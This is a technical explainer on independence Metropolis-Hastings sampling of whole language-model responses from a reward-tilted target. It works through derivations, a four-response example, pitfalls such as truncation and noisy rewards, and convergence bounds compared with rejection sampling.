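# Independence Metropolis-Hastings sampling with whole responses proposed by the base language model

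## The reward-tilted target and the sampler that draws from it

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for a fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses. π₀ denotes this distribution for the unmodified model, called the base model.

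Developers usually want responses that score higher than the base model's average on some measure. A reward function assigns this score, a number r(y), to each complete response y. The function is often a reward model, a second network that learned to score text from human comparisons. Fine-tuning changes the language model's parameters so that high-reward responses become more likely. The alternative leaves the parameters unchanged and uses extra computation on each prompt to draw several responses, score them all, and return one. Best-of-n, a common version, returns the response with the highest score.

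Independence Metropolis-Hastings sampling holds one response at a time. At each step it draws a new response from the base model, compares the rewards of the two, and then switches or stays, partly at random. As the number of draws grows, the distribution of the held response approaches one that the user fixed beforehand. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) contrasts this with best-of-n, which also draws and scores whole responses but has no fixed distribution to converge to. Raising n pushes best-of-n towards higher scores, and eventually towards responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

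### The target distribution

The distribution in question is the reward-tilted target:

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / Z

When the reward coefficient λ is 0, the target is the base model, and as λ grows, the target concentrates on the highest-reward responses. The weight of a response is ρ(y) = exp(λ r(y)). The average of ρ under the base model is Z, the constant that makes the target probabilities sum to one. Dividing the weight by Z gives the normalised weight w(y) = π_λ(y)/π₀(y), which is how many times more likely the response is under the target than under the base model. Many papers write r/β in the exponent, which corresponds to λ = 1/β.

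A case with only four possible responses makes all of this computable by hand. At λ = 1, Z comes to about 2.28.

| Response | Base probability π₀ | Reward r | Weight ρ | Target π_λ | Normalised weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.36 | 1.19 |
| C | 0.09 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.29 | 3.24 |
| D | 0.01 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.09 | 8.80 |

D has the best reward and gains the most, but it started at one in a hundred and the target still gives it less than one in ten. (The 8.80 in the last column is the largest weight, W, on which the convergence proofs for this sampler depend.)

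Why tilt by an exponential and not by something else? Because this is the distribution that standard fine-tuning aims for. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises expected reward minus a penalty for straying from the base model:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from π, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Multiply J by λ and put everything under one average:

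λ J(π) = E_π[ λ r(y) + log π₀(y) − log π(y) ]

By the definition of the target, λ r(y) + log π₀(y) equals log Z + log π_λ(y). Substituting,

λ J(π) = log Z − KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so π_λ is the unique maximiser. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) and *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) both use this identity to show that any distribution π falls short of the best possible objective by exactly (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_λ). A sampler's error, measured by this KL divergence, is therefore proportional to its shortfall in the objective.

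In the four-response case, the base model has an average reward of 0.51 and a penalty of zero, so J = 0.51. The target has an average reward of 1.20 and a penalty of 0.38, so J = 0.82. A policy that always answers D has an average reward of 3, but its penalty is log 100, about 4.61, so J = −1.61, well below the base model's value.

### Why the target resists token-by-token generation

The base model is easy to sample because it comes ready-made as a chain of next-token probabilities. The target has next-token probabilities too, but nobody can read them off. Write V(s) for the average weight of the complete responses that the base model would produce if it continued from the partial text s. Then the target's probability for the next token v is

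π_λ(v | s) = π₀(v | s) · V(s followed by v) / V(s)

and each V is a sum over every possible continuation.

Suppose that A and D begin with the same token and that B and C begin with another. The base model assigns probability 0.61 to the token that starts A and D. Responses that start with it have an average weight of 1.31, because A accounts for nearly all of their probability, while those that start with the other token average 3.80. The target therefore assigns a probability of only 0.35 to the token that starts A and D. Computing this probability requires evaluating all four responses. Pythia, a family of open language models, has a vocabulary of 50,432 tokens, so with a limit of 512 tokens there are more than 10^2,400 possible responses.

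Rohatgi and colleagues note that exact values of V would make sampling easy but are typically intractable to compute. Many people train a network to estimate V instead, but small errors in the estimate can build up over a long response. In one case that Rohatgi and colleagues construct, the estimate lags one token behind, so after each token it equals the true value of the text before that token. The next-token probabilities are then identical to the base model's, and the tilt disappears.

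Shortcuts that ignore the continuations give wrong probabilities even when every quantity they use is exact. Kurennoy and colleagues study a related problem, in which the target is the normalised geometric average of two models' probabilities for complete responses. Combining the models' next-token probabilities step by step gives one first token a probability of 5/8 instead of the correct 1/2, because the two models' probabilities are the same for the first token and differ only for later ones.

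All these difficulties come from having to weight responses before they are complete. Computing the weight of a complete response takes one call to the reward function.

### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

Metropolis-Hastings is a general recipe for sampling from a distribution π whose values one can compute only up to an unknown constant. It builds a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends on the past only through the state just before it. From the current state y, the chain draws a candidate y′ from a proposal distribution q(y′ | y) and accepts it with probability

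a(y → y′) = min{ 1, π(y′) q(y | y′) / [ π(y) q(y′ | y) ] }

If the sampler rejects the candidate, it stays at y. The acceptance ratio is the candidate's probability relative to y under the target, divided by the same relative probability under the proposal. The acceptance step uses this ratio to correct for the difference between the proposal and the target.

The reason it works is a property called detailed balance. Take two different states and multiply out the probability of being at y, proposing y′ and accepting it:

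π(y) q(y′ | y) a(y → y′) = min{ π(y) q(y′ | y), π(y′) q(y | y′) }

The right-hand side stays the same when y and y′ are swapped. So if the chain's current state follows π, the probability of being at y and moving to y′ equals the probability of being at y′ and moving to y, for every pair. Each state therefore gains as much probability as it loses in a step, and the next state also follows π. This means π is a stationary distribution of the chain.

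For a chain to converge to π from a different starting point, π must be stationary, and the chain must be able to get from any response to any other and must not be locked into a cycle. An independence sampler, whose proposals ignore the current state, meets the last two conditions when it proposes from the base model. Every response with positive target probability can be drawn at the next step, and a draw can also repeat the current response, which rules out cycles. These conditions don't determine how fast the chain converges.

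### Cancelling down to a reward difference

Now put the reward-tilted target in for π and the base model in for q. Since the proposal does not depend on the current response, q(y′ | y) is π₀(y′) and q(y | y′) is π₀(y). The ratio inside the acceptance probability is

π_λ(y′) π₀(y) / [ π_λ(y) π₀(y′) ]

Write out the target:

= [ π₀(y′) exp(λ r(y′)) / Z ] · π₀(y) / { [ π₀(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z ] · π₀(y′) }

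Z appears once above and once below, and goes:

= π₀(y′) exp(λ r(y′)) π₀(y) / [ π₀(y) exp(λ r(y)) π₀(y′) ]

So do π₀(y) and π₀(y′):

= exp(λ r(y′)) / exp(λ r(y))

which leaves the acceptance probability

a(y → y′) = min{ 1, exp(λ [r(y′) − r(y)]) }

The chain always accepts a proposed response whose reward is equal or higher. If the reward is lower, the acceptance probability falls exponentially with the difference, which is why acceptances become rare as λ grows. Adding the same constant to every reward has no effect, which is convenient because reward models trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt have no natural zero.

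Because no proposal depends on what the chain currently holds, all the expensive work can come first. With a candidate budget of M complete responses, the procedure is:

1. Draw M responses independently from the base model, in parallel if the hardware allows.
2. Compute the reward of each and store it.
3. Start by holding the first response.
4. Take the next response in the list and draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
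5. If log u is at most λ times (the new response's reward minus the held response's reward), hold the new response. Otherwise keep the old one, and count it again as the chain's state for this step.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the list runs out, then return the held response.

Kurennoy and colleagues describe their sampler as generating all the responses first and selecting among them afterwards. Selection takes M comparisons between stored numbers. The same pool of responses can be reused for several values of λ, although the answers will then be correlated. Samplers that build each proposal from the current response cannot generate all their proposals in advance, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

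In the four-response example with λ = 1, a chain at C (reward 2) that draws B (reward 1) accepts it with probability exp(−1), about 0.37. The reverse move, from B to C, is always accepted, but the base model proposes C less often than B. Detailed balance requires the two flows to match. The flow from C to B is 0.2915 × 0.30 × 0.368 and the flow from B to C is 0.3575 × 0.09 × 1, both about 0.032.

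The first held response follows the base probabilities, 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. After one accept-or-reject step the probabilities are 0.43, 0.39, 0.15 and 0.02, compared with target probabilities of 0.26, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.09. D is proportionally much further from its target than the others because the base model has to produce it before the chain can keep it. Once the chain holds D, it keeps D in 89 per cent of steps.

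Those repeats matter when someone uses the whole chain and not only its last state, for instance to estimate an average. If a user records only the accepted proposals and discards the repeats, the long-run shares of the four responses will be 0.45, 0.38, 0.15 and 0.02, which are closer to the base model's probabilities than to the target's. Descriptions of these methods are sometimes imprecise about this. Faria and Smith write that their procedure returns the accepted samples, but their update rule correctly repeats the held response after a rejection.

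### When the probabilities cancel

The cancellation happens whenever the target is the proposal multiplied by some factor, and it leaves only that factor in the acceptance ratio. This also holds for factors other than rewards and proposals other than whole responses. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* gives an example at the level of a single token.

That 2026 paper concerns diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a text in varying order. Its sampler proposes a token with probabilities given by the model's local scores. The target multiplies those probabilities by the exponential of a correction for the rest of the text, so the acceptance probability depends only on the difference between the corrections for the current and proposed tokens.

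The condition is easy to break by accident. The base model in the target and the base model that produces the proposals have to be the same distribution, down to the prompt, the temperature (a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities), any truncation of unlikely tokens, and the length cap. If proposals come from some other distribution q, the correct ratio is

[ π₀(y′) / q(y′) ] · [ q(y) / π₀(y) ] · exp(λ [r(y′) − r(y)])

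and the sampler needs the log-probability of every response under two distributions. Faria and Smith give this as the price of more elaborate proposals, such as asking the model to revise its own answer. Their own proposal, suffix resampling, keeps the start of the current response and regenerates the rest from the base model. There the token probabilities do cancel, but a ratio of the two responses' lengths remains.

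Changing the proposal q but keeping the reward-only rule is perhaps a worse mistake. It produces no error, and the chain still converges, but to the distribution proportional to q(y) · exp(λ r(y)) instead of the intended target. If the proposal draws each of the four responses with probability 1/4, the chain converges to probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. D then has a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 9 per cent under the intended target. The reward-only rule accepts a move from C to B 37 per cent of the time, while the correct ratio always accepts it, because B's higher base probability more than makes up for its lower reward.

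*Quest* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses a target that leaves out the base model. It samples translations in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is an automatic estimate of translation quality. The proposals come from a language model, so the model's probabilities remain in the acceptance ratio and the method needs access to them. The paper also covers the reward-tilted target as a variant, for which these probabilities cancel.

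Truncation is the subtlest of these settings. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and both rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that rescaling at every step distorts the distribution over whole strings and can reverse which of two strings is more likely. An undistorted distribution would remove the same strings but rescale only once, at the end. In the worst case, the KL divergence between the two distributions grows in proportion to the maximum length. For top-p sampling with p = 0.95 and a maximum of 512 tokens, the paper's upper bound on this divergence comes to about 26 nats.

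Gareev and colleagues then use independence Metropolis-Hastings to remove the distortion. Their problem has no reward. They propose from the step-by-step version and target the undistorted one, so the probabilities cancel only partly, leaving for each string the product, over its tokens, of the probability mass that truncation kept at that step.

The acceptance ratio cannot correct for target responses that the proposal never produces. The proposal must therefore give positive probability to every response that has positive probability under the target, as *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) states. If truncation removes D, the best of the four responses, the chain converges to probabilities of 0.29, 0.39 and 0.32 on the other three, and nothing in its acceptance decisions shows that D is missing.

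There are two defensible ways to treat responses that reach the length cap. Gareev and colleagues define a capped model so that a text reaching the limit ends there with certainty, which means a cut-off text counts as a complete response and is rewarded as it stands. A user can instead discard cut-off texts and draw again, which changes the base model to the original one conditional on finishing within the cap. The reward-only acceptance rule is correct in both cases, but the two choices give different target distributions.

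### Samples, scores and noisy scores

With matched settings, the sampler doesn't use the base model's probabilities. It needs only complete responses from the base model and a reward for each, so in principle it can run on a closed model behind a commercial interface. Faria and Smith make this point about their suffix-based sampler, although they ran their experiments on models with open weights. If the provider of a closed model adds hidden instructions or truncation, π₀ is the distribution the provider serves, and the target is a tilt of that distribution.

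Real scores can be noisy. A language model acting as judge may give the same response a 6 on one occasion and an 8 on the next, and what this does to the sampler depends on a small detail of bookkeeping. Say that the scorer returns a random score s for response y, and that the sampler stores s with y for as long as it holds y. The pair (y, s) then plays the part of the response. The proposal draws pairs, the weight of a pair is exp(λ s), and the whole cancellation goes through as before. Averaging over the scores, the chain's target for y is proportional to

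π₀(y) · E[ exp(λ s) | y ]

If the score is normally distributed around r(y) with variance σ², the average of exp(λ × score) is exp(λ r(y) + λ²σ²/2). When σ is the same for all responses, the extra factor is absorbed into Z and the noise doesn't change the target. It does spread out the weights, so the chain moves less easily. If σ varies between responses, the target favours those with noisier scores. In the four-response case, giving only A's score a standard deviation of 1 raises A's share at λ = 1 from 0.26 to 0.37, even though its average reward is unchanged.

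Step 2 scores each response once and stores the result because rescoring the held response at every comparison makes a noisy reward do more harm. The acceptance probabilities, averaged over the noise, no longer have the ratio that detailed balance requires. In the extreme, where noise swamps the rewards, every comparison becomes a coin toss and the chain returns draws from the base model. Storing the score does not correct a reward that is consistently wrong, and the chain will then sample from the base model tilted by that wrong reward.

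### Where the method comes from

Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published the original algorithm in 1953. Hastings (1970), in *Monte Carlo sampling methods using Markov chains and their applications*, generalised it, introducing the ratio of proposal probabilities used in the modern rule. Luke Tierney's 1994 paper *Markov Chains for Exploring Posterior Distributions* treated chains with state-independent proposals as a separate class, called independence chains, and Chib and Greenberg (1995) wrote an introductory derivation of the general algorithm for statisticians. The independence version needs a proposal that resembles the target over the whole space, and Eikema and colleagues note that such proposals were rare in the older literature. Early samplers for text mostly changed one word at a time. Neural language models made whole-text proposals practical because they can generate plausible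 texts on demand. Eikema and colleagues ran the independence sampler with such proposals as a comparison for their own method. Some of their targets have the reward-tilted form, a base model times the exponential of weighted features, but their proposals included prompted and fine-tuned models as well as the plain base model.

Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, explicitly state the reward-only rule for independent proposals and write out the cancellation in an appendix. They work with image generators that turn Gaussian noise into a picture with no further randomness. Their method proposes fresh noise z′ and accepts it with probability min{1, exp([R(z′) − R(z)]/λ)}, where z is the current noise, R(z) is the reward of the picture it produces, and λ is the reciprocal of the reward coefficient. Since each picture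 is a fixed function of its noise, tilting the noise distribution by the reward tilts the picture distribution in the same way. The procedure is therefore the same as the one for text, with pictures in place of responses.

Chang and Ye observe that independence Metropolis-Hastings, used as a stand-alone sampler, rejects almost every proposal once it holds a high-reward state. They call it strictly worse than best-of-n for any finite number of proposals. This is true if the aim is the highest reward in the pool, which best-of-n returns by construction, but it does not establish which method comes closer to π_λ. In their own system, they use a few of these independence steps per iteration, alongside small local moves, to move the search from one promising region to another.

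## Convergence proofs and the comparison with rejection sampling

Rejection sampling reaches the same target with the same ingredients, whole responses from the base model and a reward for each. It compares every draw with a fixed standard, r_max, the highest reward among all the responses that the base model can produce. The sampler draws y and keeps it with probability

exp(λ [r(y) − r_max]) = w(y)/W

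Otherwise it discards y and draws again, and it returns the first response that it keeps.

The probability of drawing a particular y and then keeping it is π₀(y) · w(y)/W, which equals π_λ(y)/W. Summed over all responses, this probability is 1/W, so the sampler keeps each draw with probability 1/W, and a kept draw is y with probability exactly π_λ(y). The sampler needs W draws on average for one exact sample, and repeated runs give independent samples. In the four-response example at λ = 1, it keeps A 5.0 per cent of the time, B 13.5 per cent, C 36.8 per cent and D always. Weighting these rates by the base probabilities gives an overall rate of 11.4 per cent, or one draw in 8.8.

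The independence sampler uses the reward of the response it holds where rejection sampling uses r_max. Unlike rejection sampling, it therefore needs no bound on the weights, as Brown and Jones (2022) point out in *Exact Convergence Analysis for Metropolis-Hastings Independence Samplers in Wasserstein Distances*. But it loses the exactness of rejection sampling, because after any finite number of steps the held response generally follows the target only approximately. The chain always has a response to return, whereas a rejection sampler limited to ten draws in the four-response example returns nothing 30 per cent of the time.

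### When the bound is known, too high or too low

Some rewards have an obvious maximum. Suppose that a program checks answers and gives 1 to a correct one and 0 to a wrong one, and that the base model is correct with probability q. Rejection sampling keeps every correct answer and keeps a wrong one with probability exp(−λ). The largest weight is then

W = 1 / [ q + (1 − q) exp(−λ) ]

which is never more than 1/q. With q = 0.2, an exact sample costs fewer than five draws on average, however large λ is. There is little reason to settle for an approximate chain here, unless the number of draws has to be fixed in advance.

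A learned reward model usually has no known maximum, so the user has to guess a value, r̂. If r̂ is above the true maximum r_max, the output is still exact, but the average number of draws rises by a factor of exp(λ [r̂ − r_max]). In the four-response example, where the true maximum is 3, guessing 5 raises the average from 8.8 draws to 65.

A guess below r_max does more damage. The formula now gives some responses a keeping probability above 1, which in practice means 1, so the sampler keeps y with probability min{1, exp(λ [r(y) − r̂])}. Its output is then proportional to

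π₀(y) · exp(λ min{r(y), r̂})

This is the base model tilted by a clipped reward, in which every response above r̂ counts as if it had scored exactly r̂. If the user has never seen D and sets r̂ = 2, the four responses come out with probabilities of 0.28, 0.38, 0.31 and 0.03. D gets less than half of its proper 0.09, and further sampling reproduces the same wrong distribution. The sampler also looks more efficient than before, since it now keeps 29 per cent of its draws. (Someone who distrusts the highest scores may want a clipped reward, but then the clipping should be deliberate.)

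A Metropolis-Hastings step can repair the low guess. Use the faulty rejection sampler as the proposal, and the correct acceptance probability for moving from y to y′ becomes

min{ 1, exp(λ [ max{r(y′), r̂} − max{r(y), r̂} ]) }

so the chain accepts everything until it holds a response that scores above r̂. With r̂ = 2, the largest ratio of target to proposal falls from 8.8 to 2.57, but each proposal now costs 3.43 base-model draws on average. The product is 8.8 again. The repair removes the bias, and the cost set by the largest weight stays where it was.

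### The chain that starts from the top response

Let y* be a response with the largest weight W. No proposal can have a higher weight, so a chain that holds y* accepts a proposal y′ with probability w(y′)/W. That is the rejection sampler's rule. While the chain waits at y* it is running rejection sampling, and the first response that it accepts is an exact draw from π_λ. (A fresh copy of y* counts as an acceptance here, although the held text does not change.)

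Write K(y, ·) for the distribution of the next held response when the current one is y, and δ for the distribution that puts all its probability on y*. The argument just given says that

K(y*, ·) = (1/W) π_λ + (1 − 1/W) δ

Because the target is stationary, only the second part changes at the next step, and it splits again in the same proportions. After n steps from y*, the distribution is

[ 1 − (1 − 1/W)ⁿ ] π_λ + (1 − 1/W)ⁿ δ

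and its total variation distance from the target is exactly (1 − 1/W)ⁿ · [1 − π_λ(y*)].

*Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms* (Wang, 2020) derives this law and uses it as the worst case for the sampler. In the four-response example, y* is D and the acceptance probability from D is 11.4 per cent. The distance after n steps is 0.912 × 0.886ⁿ, which first falls below 0.01 at step 38.

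Using the identity to sample exactly requires recognising y*, which requires knowing r_max, and anyone who knows r_max can run rejection sampling directly. The same limit applies to coupling from the past, which draws exact samples using some Markov chains by running copies from every possible starting state, all with the same random numbers, until they merge. In the independence sampler, the copy at y* is the least likely to accept a proposal. When it accepts one, every other copy accepts it too, and they all merge. Following Murdoch and Green (1998), Wang concludes that coupling from the past is simply rejection sampling for this sampler.

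Users start the chain from a base-model draw and not from y*, but the number 1 − 1/W governs that case as well. Any chain that holds another response accepts y* whenever the base model proposes it. If h is the current probability of holding y*, the next one is π₀(y*) + (1 − 1/W) h. Starting from h = π₀(y*), this recursion gives, after a budget of M draws,

P(holding y*) = π_λ(y*) · [ 1 − (1 − 1/W)^M ]

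The proportional shortfall, (1 − 1/W)^M, equals the probability that a rejection sampler rejects all M draws. With ten draws in the example, the shortfall is 30 per cent, so the chain is at D with probability 0.062 instead of 0.088.

### Convergence from any start

The general proof starts from a lower bound on every possible move. If the chain holds y, the probability that it proposes and accepts y′ is

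π₀(y′) · min{ 1, w(y′)/w(y) } ≥ π₀(y′) · w(y′)/W = π_λ(y′)/W

The inequality holds because neither w(y) nor w(y′) exceeds W. Whatever the chain holds, then, its next distribution contains a copy of the target scaled down by W. Probabilists call this a minorisation condition. It lets us split each step into two parts:

K(y, ·) = (1/W) π_λ + (1 − 1/W) Q(y, ·)

where Q(y, ·) is whatever remains after removing the target's share and rescaling. From y*, the remainder Q is simply "stay put". From other responses it is a more complicated distribution, but the proof never needs its form.

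One can think of each step as the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/W. On heads the chain takes a fresh draw from the target, and on tails it moves according to Q. Now run a second chain that already follows the target, toss one coin for both, and on heads give both the same draw. From then on the two chains move together. After n steps the probability that no head has come up is (1 − 1/W)ⁿ, which bounds the distance between their distributions. (The coin belongs to the proof only, since no one can carry out the step "draw from the target".)

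A slightly sharper version keeps track of where the chain began. Let μ be the starting distribution, and write μK and μQ for the result of moving a draw from μ by K or by Q. Since π_λK = π_λ, subtracting the split for π_λ from the split for μ cancels the common part:

μK − π_λ = (1 − 1/W) (μQ − π_λQ)

Applying the same random move to two distributions never increases the total variation distance between them. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the target by at most 1 − 1/W, so after n steps the distance is at most (1 − 1/W)ⁿ times its starting value.

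Mengersen and Tweedie published the upper bound in *Rates of convergence of the Hastings and Metropolis algorithms* (1996), and Wang supplied the lower bound that shows how tight it is. For continuous distributions, the worst starting point gives exactly (1 − 1/W)ⁿ. Responses are discrete, so the worst case lies between (1 − 1/W)ⁿ · [1 − π_λ(y*)] and (1 − 1/W)ⁿ · [1 − p_min], where p_min is the smallest target probability of any response. In the four-response example, D has both the largest weight and the smallest target probability, so the two limits coincide. For long texts, both factors in square brackets are normally so close to 1 that the distinction hardly matters.

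Under the formula, guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 takes about 7 steps when W = 2, 44 when W = 10 and 458 when W = 100 (Wang). For large W, this number is close to 4.6W.

Wang also proves that, on a finite set, every starting response gives the same long-run rate, 1 − 1/W. A good start therefore changes only the constant factor, but that can make a large difference. In the example, the distance after nine steps is 0.31 when the chain starts at D and 0.028 when it starts from a base-model draw. The general bound for the base-model start is 0.11.

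Total variation treats two responses as entirely different even if they differ by one comma, while Wasserstein distances account for how far apart they are under a chosen metric. Brown and Jones find that, on continuous spaces and under mild conditions, the convergence rate is the same in both. The top-response identity shows why this is also true for text when the chain starts at y*. The Wasserstein distance after n steps is (1 − 1/W)ⁿ times the average distance between y* and a draw from the target, so the metric affects the average distance but not the rate.

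### What converges slowly and what does not

The rate 1 − 1/W describes the slowest part of the process. Jun Liu's 1996 paper *Metropolized independent sampling with comparisons to rejection sampling and importance sampling* gives all the other rates for finite spaces, as eigenvalues of the chain's transition matrix. An eigenvalue of 0.7 means that one particular discrepancy between the current distribution and the target shrinks to 70 per cent of its size at each step. In the form that Wang reports, the responses are ordered from the largest weight to the smallest, and w_k is the weight of response k. The k-th eigenvalue below 1 is then the sum of π₀(y) − π_λ(y)/w_k over response k and all those after it.

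The formula gives the probability that a chain holding response k rejects its next proposal. The values for the four responses are as follows, together with the position after a budget of ten draws.

| Response held | Chance of rejecting the next proposal | Probability after ten draws, relative to target |
|---|---|---|
| D | 88.6% | 0.70 |
| C | 70.8% | 0.99 |
| B | 37.9% | 1.05 |
| A | 0% | 1.05 |

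The error in the split between D and the rest shrinks most slowly, with eigenvalue 0.886. The error in the split between C and the pair A and B shrinks faster, and the error in the split between A and B shrinks fastest, with eigenvalue 0.379. After ten draws, A, B and C are within about 5 per cent of their target probabilities, while D is still 30 per cent below its target.

When estimating an average, a rejection sampler that makes T draws keeps about T/W independent samples, so for large T the variance of its estimate is W/T times the variance of the quantity under the target. The chain instead averages over all T of its states, which are correlated. Wang shows that the variance of this estimate is between 1/T and (2W − 1)/T times the same target variance. For the same precision, the chain therefore needs about twice as many draws as rejection sampling at worst, and 1/W as many at best.

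These bounds imply that the chain is at least roughly half as efficient as rejection sampling, whereas Wang summarises Liu's comparison as at most half. In the example with four responses, which method is more efficient depends on the quantity estimated. Rejection sampling has a factor of 8.8 for every quantity, while the chain's factor is 16.6 for the frequency of D, 9.1 for the average reward, and 2.2 for a quantity that depends only on how A and B divide their joint share. This comparison assumes that the rejection sampler uses the exact r_max. A cautious guess at the bound would increase the rejection sampler's variance and leave the chain's unchanged.

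### Large and unbounded weights

Mengersen and Tweedie also proved that the independence sampler converges geometrically if and only if the weights have a finite upper bound. Convergence is geometric if the distance from the target shrinks at least as fast as a constant factor per step. When the weights are bounded, the same factor applies from every starting point.

With a length cap there are finitely many responses, so W is always finite and the condition holds automatically. The useful question is how large W is. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, then Z is at least exp(λ r_min), which gives

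W ≤ exp(λ [r_max − r_min])

This bound can be far too pessimistic. For the answer-checking reward with q = 0.2 and λ = 5, it gives 148, while the true value is 4.9. The bound doesn't depend on how often the base model produces good responses, which determines Z. Replacing r_min with the base model's average reward also gives a valid bound, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. In the four-response example, this lowers the bound from 20.1 to 12.1, while the true W is 8.8.

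W can also be misleading, because a single response that the base model almost never produces can make it enormous. Suppose the example has a fifth response, E, with a base probability of one in a billion and a reward of 12. E's weight raises W to about 71,000, and the geometric bound then requires roughly 330,000 steps to guarantee that a chain from any start is within a distance of 0.01 of the target. Yet the target gives E a probability of only 0.00007, so a chain that never visits E can still be extremely close to the target.

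An exact result in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Two chains start from different responses and use the same proposals and the same random numbers. The chain with the higher-weight response accepts a proposal only if the other chain does too, so they meet as soon as it accepts. The distance between the two chains' distributions after n steps is exactly the larger of their initial rejection probabilities, raised to the power n. The theorem covers discrete spaces, so it applies to text.

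To measure the distance from the target, we start the second chain from a target draw. A chain at a response of weight w accepts a proposal with probability at most 1/w, and close to 1/w when nearly all of the target lies at lower weights. After n steps, a chain that started at a weight well below n has almost certainly moved, while one that started well above n probably has not. The remaining error therefore depends mainly on the share of the target at weights above n.

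Daeijavad and Asoodeh (2026), in *Local and Global Contraction Principles for MCMC Mixing*, build this division into their bound. Choose a threshold R, and call the responses with weight at most R the core. Let h be the target's probability of the core and H = 1 − h that of the tail. From any response in the core, the chain accepts with probability at least h/R, by the minorisation argument with R in place of W and the sum restricted to the core. After n steps their bound on the distance is a constant times

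exp(−n h/R) + H

and the user may choose whichever R makes it smallest. A low threshold makes the first term shrink quickly but leaves more of the target in the tail.

Their theorem assumes a warm start, meaning that the starting distribution is nowhere more than a fixed multiple of the target. It also assumes that no single outcome has positive probability under the proposal, which is false for text. Neither assumption is essential to the idea. Combining their lower bound on acceptance with the exact pair result of Deligiannidis and colleagues gives, for a chain that starts from a base-model draw,

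distance after n steps ≤ (1 − h/R)ⁿ + H (1 + 1/R)

The first term covers pairs of starts that both lie in the core. The second bounds the probability that either start lies in the tail, using the fact that the base model assigns the tail a probability of at most H/R. In the example with E included, if the threshold is set at D's weight, 8.8, the bound is 0.0081 after 40 steps, whereas the worst-case analysis required hundreds of thousands of steps.

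The division helps only when the tail has little probability under the target. If E's reward is raised from 12 to 25, E takes 97 per cent of the target probability, but the base model still produces it only once in a billion draws. No threshold then gives a useful bound at a modest number of steps, because the chain cannot return a response it has never drawn.

The weights can be unbounded only if the set of possible responses is infinite. For example, if the base model has no length cap and stops with probability 0.01 after each token, and the reward is 0.001 per token, the weight grows exponentially with length, without limit. At λ = 5 the target still exists, with an average length of about 199 tokens compared with 100 under the base model, but by Mengersen and Tweedie's theorem the chain does not converge geometrically. Above λ ≈ 10.05, Z is infinite and the target does not exist.

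For such cases, Deligiannidis and colleagues prove polynomial rates. If the average of w^p under the proposal is finite for some p > 1, and the chain starts from a base-model draw, the distance after n steps is at most a constant times (1 + n)^−(p−1). In one of their examples, the true distance matches this rate up to logarithmic factors, so no general theorem with the same assumption can guarantee a much faster rate. In the token-counting case with λ = 5, the average of w^p is finite for p below about 2.01, and the bound falls roughly as 1/n. At λ = 8, the limit on p drops to about 1.26 and the bound falls roughly as n^(−1/4), so cutting it by a factor of ten takes about ten thousand times as many steps.

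The core-and-tail bound recovers these polynomial rates because when the average of w^p is finite, the tail size H is at most that average divided by R^(p−1). The bound also covers heavier tails. Daeijavad and Asoodeh construct a continuous example in which the average of w^p is infinite for every p > 1, and their bound still falls as 1/log n. This convergence is very slow, since halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps.

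### Drawing several responses per step

A natural attempt to speed up the chain is to give it more choice at each step. Multiple-try Metropolis, in its independence version, draws k responses and picks one of them, y′, with probability proportional to its weight. Let S be the sum of the k weights. If the chain holds y, it accepts y′ with probability

min{ 1, S / [ S − w(y′) + w(y) ] }

and with k = 1 this is the ordinary rule. The unknown constant Z cancels as before, so the raw weights ρ are enough.

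Yang and Liu (2021), in *Convergence Rate of Multiple-Try Metropolis Independent Sampler*, find the exact rate. From a response of the largest weight, the chain accepts with probability

A_k = E[ k / ( W + w(Y₁) + … + w(Y_{k−1}) ) ]

where the Y's are independent draws from the proposal, and the worst-case distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − A_k per step. The proof is the minorisation argument again, with A_k in place of 1/W. One such step costs as much as k ordinary steps, which shrink the distance by (1 − 1/W)^k. Yang and Liu prove that

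1 − A_k ≥ (1 − 1/W)^k

for every target, every proposal and every k. At equal cost, then, the multiple-try version never has the better rate.

The loss is often small. For k = 2 in the four-response example, one multiple-try step gives a factor of 0.794 and two ordinary steps give 0.786. Yang and Liu find that the loss is largest when the proposal already resembles the target and almost zero when W is large. This is because the weights of k − 1 ordinary draws add about k − 1 to the denominator of A_k, which is negligible next to a large W.

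They see one clear practical advantage in the multiple-try version, which is that a computer can process the k tries in parallel. That advantage largely disappears here because the ordinary sampler can also generate all its candidates in parallel, as Kurennoy and colleagues do.

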